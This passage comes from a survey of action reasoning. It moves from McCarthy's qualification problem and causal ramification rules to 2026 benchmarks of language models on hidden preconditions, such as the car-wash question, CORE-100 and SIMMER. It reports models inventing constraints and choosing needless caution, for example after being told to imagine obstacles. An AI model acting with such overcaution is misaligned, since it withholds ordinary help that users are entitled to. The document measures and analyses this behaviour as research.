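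Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the model's command depends on the content of its reasoning. They made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, had Qwen3-8B reason about each history, and then swapped the reasoning within each pair. With its own reasoning, the model moved the file in 45 of the unlocked histories and none of the locked ones. With the reasoning written for the unlocked history, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114. Switching the history but keeping the reasoning changed whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs. Changing only the reasoning's statements about the lock changed this in one pair. The command therefore seems to depend more on the plan and conclusion of the reasoning than on any single statement in it.

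They also tested pairs in which the background process switched the file's lock once, so the value given at the start was out of date.

| Reasoning before the command | Qwen3-8B moves the locked file | Qwen3-8B moves the unlocked file | Qwen3.5-9B moves the locked file | Qwen3.5-9B moves the unlocked file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 122 | 4 of 122 | 98 of 303 | 13 of 303 |
| Its own | 4 of 122 | 37 of 122 | 7 of 303 | 12 of 303 |
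| Written for the other history | 39 of 122 | 4 of 122 | 12 of 303 | 7 of 303 |

Without reasoning, both models moved the locked file more often than the unlocked one, which suggests they relied on the outdated value. Qwen3-8B corrected this when it used its own reasoning, but swapping the reasoning reversed the correction.

But of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations involving log files, 106 were on files that the history had last described as locked and that had not changed since, so most of the mistakes without reasoning were not failures to update. In a separate test on saved histories, giving the model a correct table of the current locks just before the command reduced the share of its attempts that were on locked files only from 49% to 32%. The model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%, while a row of dots of the same length left it at 47%. Reasoning therefore also helps the model check a precondition,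 in this case by applying the rule about locked files.

The results carry over to other models only in part. In 41 of 104 pairs where the lock had never changed, Qwen3.5-9B followed the swapped reasoning and moved the locked file. When the lock had changed, the swap made little difference, as the table shows. Reasoning reduced violations in Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the swap experiments cover only Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small models from one developer. The theoretical limit also doesn't force a model to depend on written reasoning here, because working out a lock's state after three changes takes very little computation. A larger model might work it out within its layers and ignore swapped text, so the experiment would have to be repeated on each model before using its written reasoning to predict its actions.

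## Noticing preconditions that nobody stated

Mouseli and Moayedi's prompt contained the rule against touching locked files, so the model only had to apply it. People don't write down most preconditions of everyday actions. In John McCarthy's standard example, a car won't start because someone has put a potato in its tailpipe, which is something drivers don't check for before turning the key.

Instead of listing every such obstacle, McCarthy used a single general condition, that nothing is abnormal. Let Ab(a, s) mean that something about situation s stops action a from working normally. Then

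key_in_ignition(s) ∧ ¬Ab(start, s) → engine_running(result(start, s)).

The first rule is that the car will start unless something is abnormal. Separate rules list the known causes of abnormality, such as a potato in the tailpipe, and anyone can add another without rewriting the first rule. A driver using circumscription, the method that failed on the Yale shooting problem, concludes that the car will start, then withdraws that conclusion on learning about the potato.

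Michael Thielscher showed in the 1990s that the Yale difficulty also arises here. Suppose someone pushes a potato into the tailpipe and then turns the key. Both actions normally work. If the potato stays in, the car abnormally fails to start. If the potato falls out, pushing it in has abnormally failed and the car starts. Each history has one abnormality, so circumscription doesn't settle whether the car starts, although most people would say that it doesn't. As with the gun, the solution is to consider what causes what. The potato is a reason for the engine to fail, and nothing in the story would make the potato fall out.

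In 1988, Ginsberg and Smith proposed a different method, in which a reasoner computes the result of an action and treats the action as impossible if the result breaks a general law of the domain. If one law is that a truck carries at most one tonne, the reasoner rules out loading a parcel that would bring the load to 1.2 tonnes, and the modeller doesn't have to write a weight limit into the loading action. But a broken law can also mean that the action has an indirect effect, as when truck 1 drove to B and its parcel seemed to stay at A. Someone still has to decide which laws block actions and which produce further changes, and the method can use only the laws that someone has written.

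A reasoner that relies on such defaults can overlook a real obstacle or assume one that doesn't exist. Checking the tailpipe for a potato every morning would prevent a rare breakdown, but it would usually waste the driver's time. Language models make both errors (GPT-4o-mini invented preconditions in Wu and Liu's tests), but most tests of hidden preconditions count only overlooked obstacles.

### Walking to the car wash

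In February 2026 a question spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. Many language models answered that they should walk. A planning program would solve the problem easily once somebody had described it. Washing the car requires the car to be at the car wash, walking moves only the person, and driving moves the person and the car. The question is hard for a language model because its wording leaves out where the car has to be.

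The potato is a much rarer obstacle than a missing car. Anyone describing a car wash in PDDL would list the car's presence as a precondition, but nobody would list the absence of potatoes. The car-wash question therefore tests whether a model supplies an obvious but unstated precondition, which is the easiest part of the qualification problem.

Opper, a company that provides access to many models, put the question to 53 of them in its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. On a single run, 42 answered "walk" and 11 answered "drive". Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the 11, while the newer GPT-5.2 answered "walk". When Opper repeated the question, only five models were right every time. About 10,000 people also chose between the two answers, and 71.5% chose "drive".

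To find out what drives the answer, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance. They used seven open models, five from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, whose exact probabilities researchers can read. After each question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

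A positive score means the model favours walking. They computed it at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash, where driving is always right, and once for a trip to get coffee, where the answer depends on the distance. If the unstated precondition that the car must be at the car wash determined the model's choice, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance.

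For six of the seven models, the car-wash scores started well above zero and fell as the distance grew, much as the coffee scores did, and turned negative only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash, or odds of about 4,400 to 1 and 130 to 1 in favour of walking. The precondition greatly reduced the odds in favour of walking, but not nearly enough to change the answer.

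Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint shifts the decision by a roughly constant amount without fixing it, but the shift is less constant than that suggests. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 4.9 over all distances but was 8.8 at 10 metres, so the precondition influenced that model more when the walk was shortest. The correlations between the car-wash and coffee curves, 0.80 to 0.97, are also weak evidence of a common shape, because any two curves that fall smoothly with distance will correlate strongly.

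GPT-OSS-120B chose driving at every distance, but its results on other questions suggest it had not learned the general point that some tasks need an object to be at the destination. On a wider set of such questions, it was right only 32% of the time, the second-worst result of 14 models. Li and colleagues don't count its choice of driving as reasoning about the constraint, because its score still fell with distance and it only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away (+0.9). This is weaker evidence, because a sensible reasoner might also be more confident about driving a long way, and GPT-OSS-120B answered both questions correctly at short range.

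The models in this experiment also could not reason in writing before answering, because the score depends on the first word after "Final:". The score measures a model's immediate inclination, which the model might correct if it could first write out where the car would be. That inclination was often right for other hidden preconditions. When the question offered a cheaper shop that could not do the job, five of six models still preferred the shop that could do it, at every price Li and colleagues tried.

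### Which preconditions models miss

The wider set, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts. In 142 of them, an attractive option, such as the nearest, quickest or cheapest one, fails because of an unstated constraint. Li and colleagues asked 14 models each question ten times, and another language model graded the answers.

| What the attractive option overlooks | Example | Average accuracy |
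|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object must be at the destination | Walking to the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure: a step or time window is not met | Going to a shop that has closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the place doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the means can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: a precondition is violated | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

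Presence was the hardest kind of precondition for 12 of the 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1% of these questions right, GPT-5.4 got 60.6% and Llama 4 Scout got 29.4%. Accuracy also depended on how the attractive option was worded. Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios with three strengths of cue, and average accuracy rose from 70% with a strong cue ("literally 50 meters") to 84% with a weak one ("about 2 miles").

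They don't explain why presence is so hard. The other kinds may be easier because they involve something the question mentions, such as a sofa or a flat tyre, which people often write about as a problem. Hardly anyone writes that a car has to be at the car wash. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark of cooking plans, offers a similar explanation for skipped steps such as washing dirty eggshells, which recipes rarely mention.

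### Pairs of questions with opposite answers

A model that answers "drive" may have noticed that the car must be at the car wash, or it may answer "drive" to every question of this form. To find out which, a tester has to remove the constraint and see whether the answer changes. For example, if someone is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, the car doesn't need to be there, and the model should answer "walk".

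HOB includes such rewrites, but they change too much else. The two versions differ in length by about ten words on average, and when Li and colleagues audited 100 pairs, they found only four close enough to count as minimal. So they built CORE-100, which has 100 scenarios in matched versions. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the reason not to carry the object by hand. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the best action in each version, and those actions had to be opposite. The researchers fixed the scenarios before running any model on them, and in July 2026 asked ten models to choose between two options, seven times per question.

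Let pA be how often a model chooses the cautious action, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and pR how often it does so when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR.

Selectivity is S = pA − pR, where pA is how often a model chooses the cautious action when it is needed and pR is how often it chooses that action when it isn't. A perfect model has pA = 1 and pR = 0, so S = 1. A model that always answers "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so S = 0, although it gets every question right where the constraint is present. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action 92% of the time when it was needed and 31% of the time when it wasn't, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

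| Model | Constraint applies (pA) | Constraint removed (pR) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
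| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it would rank first on a test with only constraint-present questions. It ranks fourth on selectivity because in 19 of the 100 scenarios it still chose the cautious action after the constraint was removed. All ten models invented constraints more often than they missed them, so accuracy on constraint-present questions alone overstates how well each one does. GPT-5.4, for example, scores 92% on those questions but 69% when the constraint is absent, an average of about 80%.

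DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the human raters is small relative to the uncertainty in its score, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.92. The raters' score is also biased upward, because their agreement determined which scenarios went into the benchmark.

The models still missed presence constraints more than other kinds. Averaged over all ten, they chose the cautious action in 73% of presence questions and in 92% to nearly 100% of the others. All of GPT-5.4's misses were on the 16 presence scenarios, where it was right 47% of the time. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said drive only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right, so Li and colleagues' claim that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem doesn't hold for the best models in this format. These two models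 may have learned from discussion of the original question, which had been public for five months.

Selectivity weights the two errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Someone who drives to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks to have the car washed has to go home and fetch the car. If missing a constraint is ten times as bad as inventing one, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro do about equally well, because Claude never misses a constraint. For an agent that can do serious damage, the ratio could be much higher. An agent that is unsure can also ask, but *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol asked no questions in 59 of 62 simulated science tasks that it failed only when the description was incomplete.

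CORE-100 deliberately leaves out the hardest part of the qualification problem, which is judging how much to worry about an uncertain obstacle. Li and colleagues dropped scenarios in which the obstacle was only probable or open to dispute, such as whether a jewellery shop would replace a watch battery. The raters would also have rejected the example of a potato in the tailpipe.

Newer models did badly on a test with more distracting detail. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and adds numbers that make the requests look like arithmetic questions. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5%, the two best scores among 12 models. Both models came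 out in April 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them.

Wu and colleagues kept the questions that a strong model had failed, so the scores don't measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. They report that missing prerequisites, like the spoon's lack of a solid bowl, were consistently the hardest kind. That fits Claude Opus 4.7, which passed only 30% of those questions, but GPT-5.5 did better on them than on any other kind, passing 53%. Every request in the test is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

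### Prompts that seem to help

Several researchers have tried to fix the car-wash failure with better instructions. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six prompts. Without instructions, it never gave the correct answer, which is to drive. A template that made it write out the situation, the task, the action and the result raised its score to 85%. Adding facts to the prompt, such as where the car was parked, raised it only to 30%, perhaps because the model still had to infer why they mattered.

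The template can fail when it is part of a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with the template alone. When the template was part of a longer prompt of the kind commercial products use, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one such prompt and in six of 20 with another.

Both studies scored only the original question, so their results can't show whether a template makes a model think about the car or just makes it say "drive" more often. Li and colleagues checked for this on CORE-100 by comparing four models' selectivity with and without each of three instructions (think step by step, list the necessary conditions, break the goal into steps). Only one of the 12 improvements was significant after correction for multiple tests, a 0.04 rise in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was told to break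 the goal into steps.

Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it slightly worse. Its unnecessary caution rose by five percentage points, while how often it was cautious when it should be hardly changed. A fourth instruction asked models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. This raised DeepSeek R1's unnecessary caution by 31 points, which cut its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. The model apparently treated the imagined obstacle as real.

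On HOB, the instruction to list conditions had seemed to work, raising the share of all 500 prompts that GPT-5.4 got right ten times out of ten from 66% to 75%. Li and colleagues present this as an apparent fix whose weakness paired scoring exposes, but that can't fully explain GPT-5.4's results, because its HOB score rose on both constraint-present and constraint-removed prompts. The two benchmarks also differ in their questions, answer format and scoring, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't say which difference matters. Llama 4 Scout is a clearer example of a misleading gain, because its overall score rose by about seven points while its score on prompts with a hidden constraint fell from 67% to 57%.

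Automatic graders can also make the second error. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes. When its instructions also described the constraint from the original question, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to versions without that constraint.

### Is the knowledge there but unused?

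A model that answers "walk" presumably has the information that a car wash cleans cars on the premises. Three of the same researchers, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), argue in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* that the failure lies in using this information. They set out four conditions and tested them inside two open models with probes and activation patching. The probes' task was to distinguish prompts where the constraint applied from prompts where it had been removed, using the model's vector at the last token of the question. For patching, the researchers ran the model on a prompt that stated the constraint explicitly, copied the vector at that prompt's last token, and inserted it while the model processed the original question.

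| Condition | What it requires | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The probe is right more than 80% of the time | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry | The probe does about equally well on both kinds of prompt (within 5 points) | 1.1 points apart | 2.4 points apart |
| Routing | The probe's output correlates with the model's preference for the right answer (at least 0.30) | 0.125 | 0.224 |
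| Repair | Patching raises that preference by more than 1 where the constraint applies, and changes it by at most 1 where it doesn't | +6.38 and −0.84 | −0.07 and +0.03 |

Both models met the first two conditions and failed the third, which Li, Krishnan and Padman interpret as knowledge that doesn't affect the decision. Patching worked only in Qwen3-14B, where it multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 590 (converted from a difference in natural logarithms) and had little effect on prompts with the constraint removed.

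A simpler explanation for the probe results is that the probes detected differences in wording rather than the constraint. The scenarios came from HOB, and the researchers collected their data in May 2026, before they had validated the minimal pairs. If the prompts differed as much as HOB's usually do, a probe could have separated them by length or typical phrasing alone. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was already 82% accurate at layer 2 and 87.5% at layer 4, close to its best result, which seems early for a model to have determined whether an errand needs a car. The output of a probe that detects wording would also correlate only weakly with the model's choice. The first and third results are therefore equally consistent with the model having knowledge it doesn't use and with the probe detecting irrelevant wording. Repeating the probes on CORE-100, where the median pair differs by two tokens,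 would help distinguish these explanations.

The patching result is stronger because patching changes the model's preference. It shows that Qwen3-14B can use a constraint once a prompt states it. But the inserted vector comes from such a prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model inferred the constraint when answering the original question. The failure in GPT-OSS-20B is hard to interpret because the researchers replaced only one vector at one layer, and they acknowledge that changing several layers might have worked.

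Behavioural tests support a weaker version of the claim. On CORE-100, adding a clause that states the prerequisite, such as the couch being too heavy to carry, raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's fabric cover, made almost no difference. The models can therefore apply such a constraint but often miss it when the prompt doesn't state it.

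Wu and colleagues found something similar. They took cases in which four models had noticed that a request was impossible but had helped anyway, then asked the models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the new answers correctly identified the problem, which was to be expected because the model had already mentioned it in every case they chose. The test did not cover answers in which a model never raised the problem, which made up 31% of answers for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60% for DeepSeek R1.

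In the first set of answers, noticing an obstacle did not always stop GLM-5.1 from going along with the request. It noticed the problem and refused in 27% of its answers, but noticed it and complied in 44%. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86% of the time after recognising a trap, but that calculation leaves out all the refusals. Including them lowers the rate to about 56%.

"Know but do not use" also fits only one of the two errors, under-applying a constraint. Li, Krishnan and Padman classify seven of their 14 models as over-applying constraints and only two as under-applying them. A model that drives to buy a gift card, for example, is using the constraint where it doesn't belong. They describe over-application as a separate bias towards caution, but they did not examine the internals of the two models that showed it most, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Opus 4.6.

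Their results on prompting are hard to reconcile with *The Model Says Walk*. They tested the same four instructions and found that each one lowered accuracy on constraint-removed questions by more than 40 percentage points on average. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions lowered its accuracy by 45 points, compared with five on CORE-100. They also report that accuracy on these questions collapsed when models used extended reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 1% and 4% in three of four settings, and their table gives −2% for the fourth, which is impossible because accuracy can't be negative.

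DeepSeek R1's results suggest that the measurement is at fault. R1 always reasons before it answers and has no setting for how long, so the experiment on extended reasoning didn't change how it worked. Yet its accuracy on constraint-removed questions was 76% in the main test and 17% to 20% in this one. The grader is a likely cause. The same kind of judge had graded HOB, and a judge that has been given the original constraint can mark correct answers wrong, as GPT-5.4 did in the later grading test. The CORE-100 figures are more trustworthy because a simple program read them directly from each model's choice.

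### Impossible or only unlikely

A default such as "the car will start" is useful only if a reasoner can tell the impossible from the unlikely. A potato in the tailpipe is possible but unlikely, so a driver can ignore it until there is some sign of it. A car can't go through a car wash while it is parked at home, so no plan should depend on that happening.

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models distinguish unlikely events from impossible ones when they predict text. They compared the probabilities that 35 models gave to pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For example, a car could get a parking ticket from an explorer, though that would be odd, but it could not get one from a brake. Because "brake" is more closely related to cars, a model that relies on word associations may give the impossible sentence the higher probability.

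The models did well when the possible event was also typical, as when a doctor discovers a cure. They did worse when it was unusual, and worse still when the impossible word was related to the topic. When the possible word was unusual and unrelated to the topic but the impossible word was related, every model performed at or below chance. The pattern was the same in English and Mandarin. In the Pythia family, whose ten models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither larger size nor further training raised accuracy on this hardest kind of pair above chance, though both helped on the others.

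A related word can mislead a model much as "50 metres" does in the car-wash question. In both cases the model often follows a strong association instead of a fact about what can happen. But Michaelov and colleagues tested only models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and only sentences in which a lifeless object does something only a living thing can do. The probability of a sentence also depends on how often people use its words, and the researchers found that more common words did raise the models' preference. A model could therefore give the brake sentence a higher probability and still answer correctly if someone asked whether a brake can write a parking ticket.

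## Inferring indirect effects

In the two-town example, the parcel inside truck 1 should have moved to B with it. If a reasoner is given the law about parcels in trucks as a state constraint and changes as few facts as possible while keeping the law true, it can't determine whether the parcel travels to B or falls out of the truck at A. Both outcomes satisfy the law without a needless change. In the 1990s several researchers concluded that a reasoner needs information about what causes what, which state constraints don't provide.

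### A suitcase with two latches

Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, argues that constraints on what is true in every state are too weak to determine an action's indirect effects. Lifschitz, in *From C-Believed Propositions to the Causal Calculator*, describes Lin's main example, a suitcase with two latches and a spring that opens it as soon as both latches are up. The state constraint is

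up1 ∧ up2 → open.

Suppose latch 1 is down, latch 2 is up and the suitcase is closed, and someone raises latch 1. If nothing else changed, both latches would be up and the suitcase would be closed, which breaks the constraint. Three states with latch 1 up satisfy it:

| Latch 2 | Suitcase | Changes besides latch 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Open | The suitcase opened |
| Down | Closed | Latch 2 dropped |
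| Down | Open | Latch 2 dropped and the suitcase opened |

Minimal change rules out the last state because it includes the changes from both of the others. It doesn't favor one of the first two over the other, so a reasoner can conclude only that either the suitcase opened or latch 2 dropped. The Yale shooting puzzle led to the same kind of tie.

The tie arises because the constraint is logically equivalent to

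up1 ∧ ¬open → ¬up2.

This is also true in every state and useful as evidence. Someone who sees a closed suitcase with latch 1 up can conclude that latch 2 is down, but the suitcase being closed doesn't cause latch 2 to be down. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, makes the same point with a lamp that is on only when two switches are closed, and warns against using this kind of evidence to work out what an action causes. Lifschitz traces the distinction between evidence and cause to a 1988 paper by Judea Pearl. Rain makes grass wet, and wet grass suggests that the sprinkler is on, but it would be wrong to combine the two rules and infer from rain that the sprinkler is on.

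An early repair divided fluents into those that persist by default, such as the latches, and those that follow from them, such as whether the suitcase is open. Thielscher argues that some fluents don't fit permanently into either class. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that closing either one opens the other. Either switch can then cause the other to change or be changed by it.

### Rules that work in one direction

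McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, replace the constraint with a one-way rule:

up1 ∧ up2 ⇒ open.

A reasoner may use this rule to infer that the suitcase opens, but not to infer anything about a latch from a closed suitcase. Let S be the old state, written as a full list of what is true and what is false, and let E be the action's direct effects. A state S′ is a possible next state if

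S′ = everything that follows from (S ∩ S′) ∪ E by the one-way rules.

The facts that hold both before and after the action, S ∩ S′, need no explanation. Every other fact in the new state must be a direct effect of the action or follow from a rule.

In the state where the suitcase opens, latch 2 has stayed up, latch 1 is up as a direct effect, and we can derive from the rule that the suitcase is open. In the state where latch 2 drops, the suitcase has stayed closed and latch 1 is up, but we can't derive from any rule that latch 2 is down, so the definition excludes this state. We could have derived that latch 2 is down from the original two-way constraint. McCain and Turner also proved that if ordinary constraints replace the one-way rules, their definition selects exactly the same states as minimal change, so the rule's direction is what removes the unwanted answer.

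One-way rules also help with a difficulty in Ginsberg and Smith's method, which could not tell whether a broken law blocks an action or causes a further change. In an example that McCain and Turner adapted, an emperor allows at most one of two blocks to be yellow. The second block is yellow and someone wants to paint the first one yellow. If the decree is an ordinary constraint, painting the first block changes the colour of the second. McCain and Turner instead write

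yellow1 ∧ yellow2 ⇒ False.

This rule can't derive a new colour for either block, so no next state exists and the action is impossible. Someone still has to decide which kind of law the decree is, but they can now write that decision down.

In Thielscher's method, the reasoner first applies an action's direct effects, even if the result breaks a constraint. It then applies rules such as "closing switch 1 causes the light to come on if switch 2 is closed", one at a time, until the state satisfies every constraint. An indirect effect can trigger another, as when the light sets off a detector. The reasoner also keeps a list of the changes made so far. If someone closes one of the two switches joined by a spring while the other is closed, the provisional state is the same whichever switch the person touched, because both are now closed. The reasoner needs the list to tell which switch should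 open.

Lin's solution adds a statement to the logic, Caused(p, v, s), meaning that something causes fact p to have truth value v in situation s. The suitcase rule becomes

up(L1, s) ∧ up(L2, s) → Caused(open, true, s).

Lin then assumes that nothing is caused unless the rules require it, and that facts without a cause to change keep their old values. In an online discussion, Peter Grünwald objected that it isn't clear what has to happen in the real world for a fact to count as "caused" in this sense. Lifschitz replied, in effect, that the idea works as an approximation, because a logic that records only whether something has a cause, not what the cause is, has proved remarkably useful.

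*Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2003) describes a program that works out the full effects of each action from its direct effects and a set of one-way rules. One rule, which the two-town example needed, is that a package in a truck is at the truck's location. Lin also found a gap in a widely used planning domain about a monkey and some bananas. Its action for walking updated only the monkey's location, so any bananas the monkey was holding kept their old location. Given the rule that whatever the monkey holds is at the monkey's location, the program added the missing effects automatically.

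### Chains of stated rules

A program like Lin's applies every rule it has, but a language model first has to notice which rules an action triggers. Handa and colleagues tested this by adding rules to the domains in ActionReasoningBench, in chains of up to four levels. In their version of Blocksworld, a block is clear if nothing is on it and the hand isn't holding it. A clear block on the table is stable. A stable block can be painted if the hand is empty, and a block that can be painted and has nothing on top is on display.

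Suppose block A is on the table with block B on top. When the hand lifts B, A becomes clear and therefore stable, but nobody can paint it while the hand is full. Once the hand puts B down on the table, A can be painted and goes on display, although the hand moved only B. In an open question, the model must list everything that is true or false of a block.

As with the benchmark's other scores, the standard errors show how many answers each percentage is based on. If a share p of n answers is correct, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so n = p(1 − p)/SE², where SE is the standard error. After one action, o1-preview got 25% of the open questions right with a standard error of 12.49 percentage points. That gives 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.1249², or 12 answers, of which three were correct. The same calculation works for the other averages except GPT-4o's score on open questions, which is zero and so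 has a standard error of zero at any sample size.

| Correct answers | 1 action | 10 actions | 19 actions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, open | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o1-preview, open | 3 of 12 | 3 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 7 of 38 (18.4%) |
| GPT-4o, true/false | 17 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 41 of 63 (65%) |
| o1-preview, true/false | 18 of 21 | 11 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 39 of 49 (80%) |

o1-preview's open score drops after 19 actions because it got two fewer answers right, so the drop isn't evidence that longer sequences are harder. If GPT-4o answered the same 38 open questions, its true success rate could be as high as 9%, though the gap between its zero correct answers and o1-preview's seven is unlikely to be chance. The gap on true/false questions is less certain. The results table has no o1-preview scores for whole-state questions after 10 or 19 actions. On the remaining questions,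 GPT-4o got 34 of 49 right, five fewer than o1-preview, while guessing would get about half right.

GPT-4o scored zero on open questions with added rules, after scoring between 67% and 88% on the same kinds of questions without them. Handa and colleagues suspect that it relied on its memory of the public domains and so left out the added facts, and the score of zero fits this explanation.

But the zero could have other causes. An answer must be complete to count, so a model that regularly leaves out one kind of fact could get every list wrong. True/false questions don't penalise this omission, because they state the fact. The human graders, who marked only the open answers about indirect effects, may also have been stricter than the language model that marked the rest. o1-preview had probably seen the same public domains, yet it identified most of the new facts and had trouble mainly with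 negated ones. Memorisation would therefore explain the result only if the model also failed to check its answer against the prompt.

Adding the same kinds of rules to a newly written domain would test whether GPT-4o leaves out indirect effects because it remembers an older version of the domain. If it still left them out, memory couldn't be the reason. Nobody seems to have published results for newer models on these questions, so the scores cover only two models from 2024.

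### The contaminated cutting board

Handa and colleagues stated every rule in the prompt, but cooks are expected to know most kitchen rules already. *SIMMER*, published in June 2026 by three researchers at Pennsylvania State University, uses a simulated kitchen with 77 kinds of action and 262 objects, based on recipes from wikiHow and Instructables. In each of 100 tasks, a model receives a dish to make, the objects and their starting states, and definitions of the available actions. It then writes a complete plan. The average task involves about 27 actions and 32 objects.

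A program carries out the plan step by step and checks for two kinds of error. An immediate failure is a step whose preconditions don't hold, such as chopping a lettuce that is still in the fridge. A latent failure doesn't block any step but spoils the result later.

In the main example, a cook slices raw chicken on a cutting board, and the program marks the board as contaminated. Cooking the chicken makes it safe but leaves the board contaminated. When the cook then chops salad vegetables on the same board, the program marks them as contaminated too. The salad is unsafe to serve, even though every step was possible.

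The vegetables' contamination is an indirect effect, like the parcel's move. The *SIMMER* paper gives the model's definition of putting an object on a surface, which lists only two effects: the object is on the surface and the agent's hands are empty. A model that treated this definition as complete would infer by persistence that clean vegetables stay clean on a contaminated board. To avoid this mistake, it has to supply the missing causal rule itself and keep treating the board as contaminated until someone washes it.

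The researchers call a latent failure irreversible if no later step can repair it, and they count the contaminated vegetables as an example. That classification depends on the dish, because their program accepts contaminated food if the cook heats it before serving, as in a soup.

They ran the experiments in March 2026, on models that have mostly been superseded since.

| Model | Error-free plans | With immediate failures | With latent failures | With irreversible failures | Latent failures per plan |
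|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 66% | 32% | 20% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 74% | 56% | 24% | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 85% | 29% | 28% | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 96% | 48% | 36% | 1.66 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 99% | 46% | 34% | 1.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 99% | 52% | 45% | 1.09 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest plans with latent failures and GPT-5.4 had the most. But almost all of Claude's latent failures were irreversible, compared with half of GPT-5.4's, so the two models had about the same share of plans with irreversible failures. Which model planned more safely depends on how one weighs reversible failures, such as an oven left on, against irreversible ones, such as a contaminated salad.

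Two people sorted the latent failures by cause. In the first and most common group, the model failed to track how a property spreads through contact, as with the cutting board. In the second, it skipped a step that recipes take for granted. In the third, its plans made the dish but left the oven on or the fridge open. These are closer to failures of persistence, because an oven stays on until someone turns it off, though the model may not have considered turning it off part of the task. The two people agreed well overall and disagreed mainly about whether a failure belonged to the first or second group. That boundary is unclear, since not washing the board is both a skipped step and a failure to foresee contamination.

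### Predicting consequences before each step

The researchers tried several ways to improve the plans. Their own method, counterfactual foresight, is a longer prompt. Before writing each step, the model must check the current state and the action's preconditions and effects, then look for hidden hazards. It must also check that everything is in a safe state at the end. The researchers compared this method with others on GPT-5.4 and tested parts of the prompt separately.

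| Method, with GPT-5.4 | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Error-free plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Examples of latent failures | 1.06 | 0.64 | 32% |
| Self-Refine (draft, then review) | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Foresight, state tracking only | 0.69 | 1.13 | Not reported |
| Foresight, safety checks only | 1.57 | 0.55 | Not reported |
| Foresight, complete | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |
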